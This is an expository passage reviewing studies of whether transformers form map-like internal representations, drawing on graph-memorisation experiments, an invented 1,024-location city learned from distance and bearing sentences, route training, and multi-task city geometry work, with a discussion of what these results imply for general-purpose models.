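In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers to memorise a single graph of 60 places. In the main task, the network read one place and named a place directly connected to it. All the networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy. The researchers then used a rank correlation to check whether places more steps apart in the graph had hidden states that were further apart.

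| Graph | Main task | Eight-place walks | Main task, all links two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Three links per place | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The small-world graph is a ring in which each place connects to its four nearest neighbours, with a fifth of the links moved at random. In the main task, its links were two-way and the other graphs in the table had one-way links, but the last column shows that this difference doesn't explain the order of the results.

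A network can therefore learn every connection on a ring without its hidden states resembling a ring. Reddy and colleagues attribute this mainly to symmetry. They argue that every place on a ring plays the same role, so nothing forces the network to arrange the places in order. Their own results fit this explanation poorly. A one-way chain has no symmetry and scored 0.04, while the small-world graph before any links were moved is highly symmetrical and scored 0.56.

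Shared neighbours explain the results better. Training a network to give similar answers for two places favours similar representations of them. On a one-way chain or ring, no two places lead to the same next place. On a two-way ring, a place shares a neighbour with the places two steps away but none with the adjacent ones, so the network would represent places two steps apart as closer than adjacent places. On the unmodified small-world graph, adjacent places share two of their four neighbours. The researchers also point to this kind of overlap, and they found that a simple network without attention scored 0.55 on the small-world graph.

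If this is right, a square grid would be a difficult case, because adjacent places share no neighbours while diagonal ones share at least one. Reddy and colleagues did not test a square grid.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports nearly the opposite tendency. Networks arranged memorised pairs geometrically even where a look-up table would have been just as compact and easier to find. According to both papers, perfect recall doesn't require a map, but they differ on how often one appears anyway.

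### One city from a million relations

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 1,024 invented locations on a 100 by 100 kilometre grid. They further trained an existing language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one location to another but never gave coordinates.

There are 1,047,552 such relations, counting each direction separately. After training on 80% of them, the model predicted the rest with an average error of 0.11% for distance and 0.79% for bearing. After training on 40%, the errors were 2.6% and 5.4%. The researchers kept both directions of each pair together, so the model couldn't answer by reversing a sentence from its training data.

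This training was "local" only in a loose sense, because the pairs stretched across the whole city and each location appeared with hundreds of others. But the model still had to combine relations to answer questions about a new pair, and storing two coordinates for each location would be an efficient way to do that.

A non-linear probe predicted the coordinates of locations not used to fit it, with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 before the training. A linear probe's average error was 5.0 kilometres. The researchers also trained the model to say whether a location lay inside a circle or triangle. It was 97% to 98% accurate on locations left out of that extra training, so it could use what it had already learned about them to answer a new kind of question.

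#### Better answers with a less visible map

Xia and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the answers to questions, not the other words. Its errors on new pairs were even smaller, at 0.003% for distance and 0.025% for bearing, but the same probe's coordinate estimates were now off by 23 kilometres on average, with an R² of about 0.5.

The researchers conclude that a model doesn't strictly need a well-organised layout of individual locations to predict new relations. But they probed only the final hidden state of each name, so the model may still have had such a layout. It could have kept coordinates in earlier layers, or combined the necessary information only after reading a question. They also didn't edit the hidden states, so they can't tell whether the first model used the coordinates the probe found to answer questions.

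#### Adding routes

Next, the researchers trained the model on shortest routes, such as "go north on r5 for 2km", leaving 200 locations out of this stage. When asked for routes between those locations, the model never gave the exact shortest route, but its routes began about 5 kilometres from the correct start and ended about 10 kilometres from the correct destination. A model without the earlier distance and bearing training missed both points by about 49 kilometres, close to random guessing. The layout learned from distances and bearings had therefore partly carried over to routes.

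A network trained only on routes also learned a rough layout, with coordinates recoverable to about 11 kilometres. So goal-directed training can produce a map, although these routes were more helpful than the taxi directions because they stated distances and road names, and each road ran straight across the city.

When the researchers forced a detour by replacing one road in a route with another, the model chose the next road correctly only 12% of the time. It recovered better at junctions where the training routes often turned. Larger Qwen models found the shortest route more often but handled detours no better, so size didn't make up for the narrow range of training routes.

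### What carries over to general-purpose models?

The Manhattan, memorisation and invented-city experiments are more relevant to what a chatbot knows about Paris than to how it processes a description of an unfamiliar room. The walk model's task is closer to processing the room description, but that model was trained only on that task, using a million grids in the same format. Ordinary text contains few long random walks that name every place and direction, so training on it does much less to encourage a general-purpose model to learn the walk model's method.

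General-purpose models learn from many kinds of spatial text, including directions, descriptions and tables of distances. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives some reason to think that this variety helps. Park trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by numbers. The seven kinds of question included the distance between two cities and whether two lines between cities crossed.

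Networks trained on one kind of question arranged the cities very differently from one another. Networks trained on two or three kinds arranged them much more alike, with a similarity of about 0.85 out of 1 even when the networks had no kind of question in common. When a network was trained on all seven kinds, a simple plot of its hidden states looked like a map of the world. But every question came from a single set of exact coordinates, whereas real texts about places are incomplete and sometimes wrong.

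The final stages of a chatbot's training may make its map harder to read. Developers often train models on good answers to questions. Xia and colleagues trained one version of their model in much the same way, and it answered best but had the least readable coordinates. If the same thing happens in larger models, a poor probe score would be weak evidence that a model lacks spatial knowledge.

Giving a general-purpose model more spatial training also has drawbacks. The invented-city training damaged Qwen's general language ability. Park also found that a network with a good map may not add new places to it. He taught 100 invented Atlantic cities to the network that had learned all seven tasks. After training mainly on questions about angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after training mainly on distances, it could use them only for distances. In tests that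 combined two kinds of question, including distances made the errors in the new cities' decoded positions nearly ten times as large.
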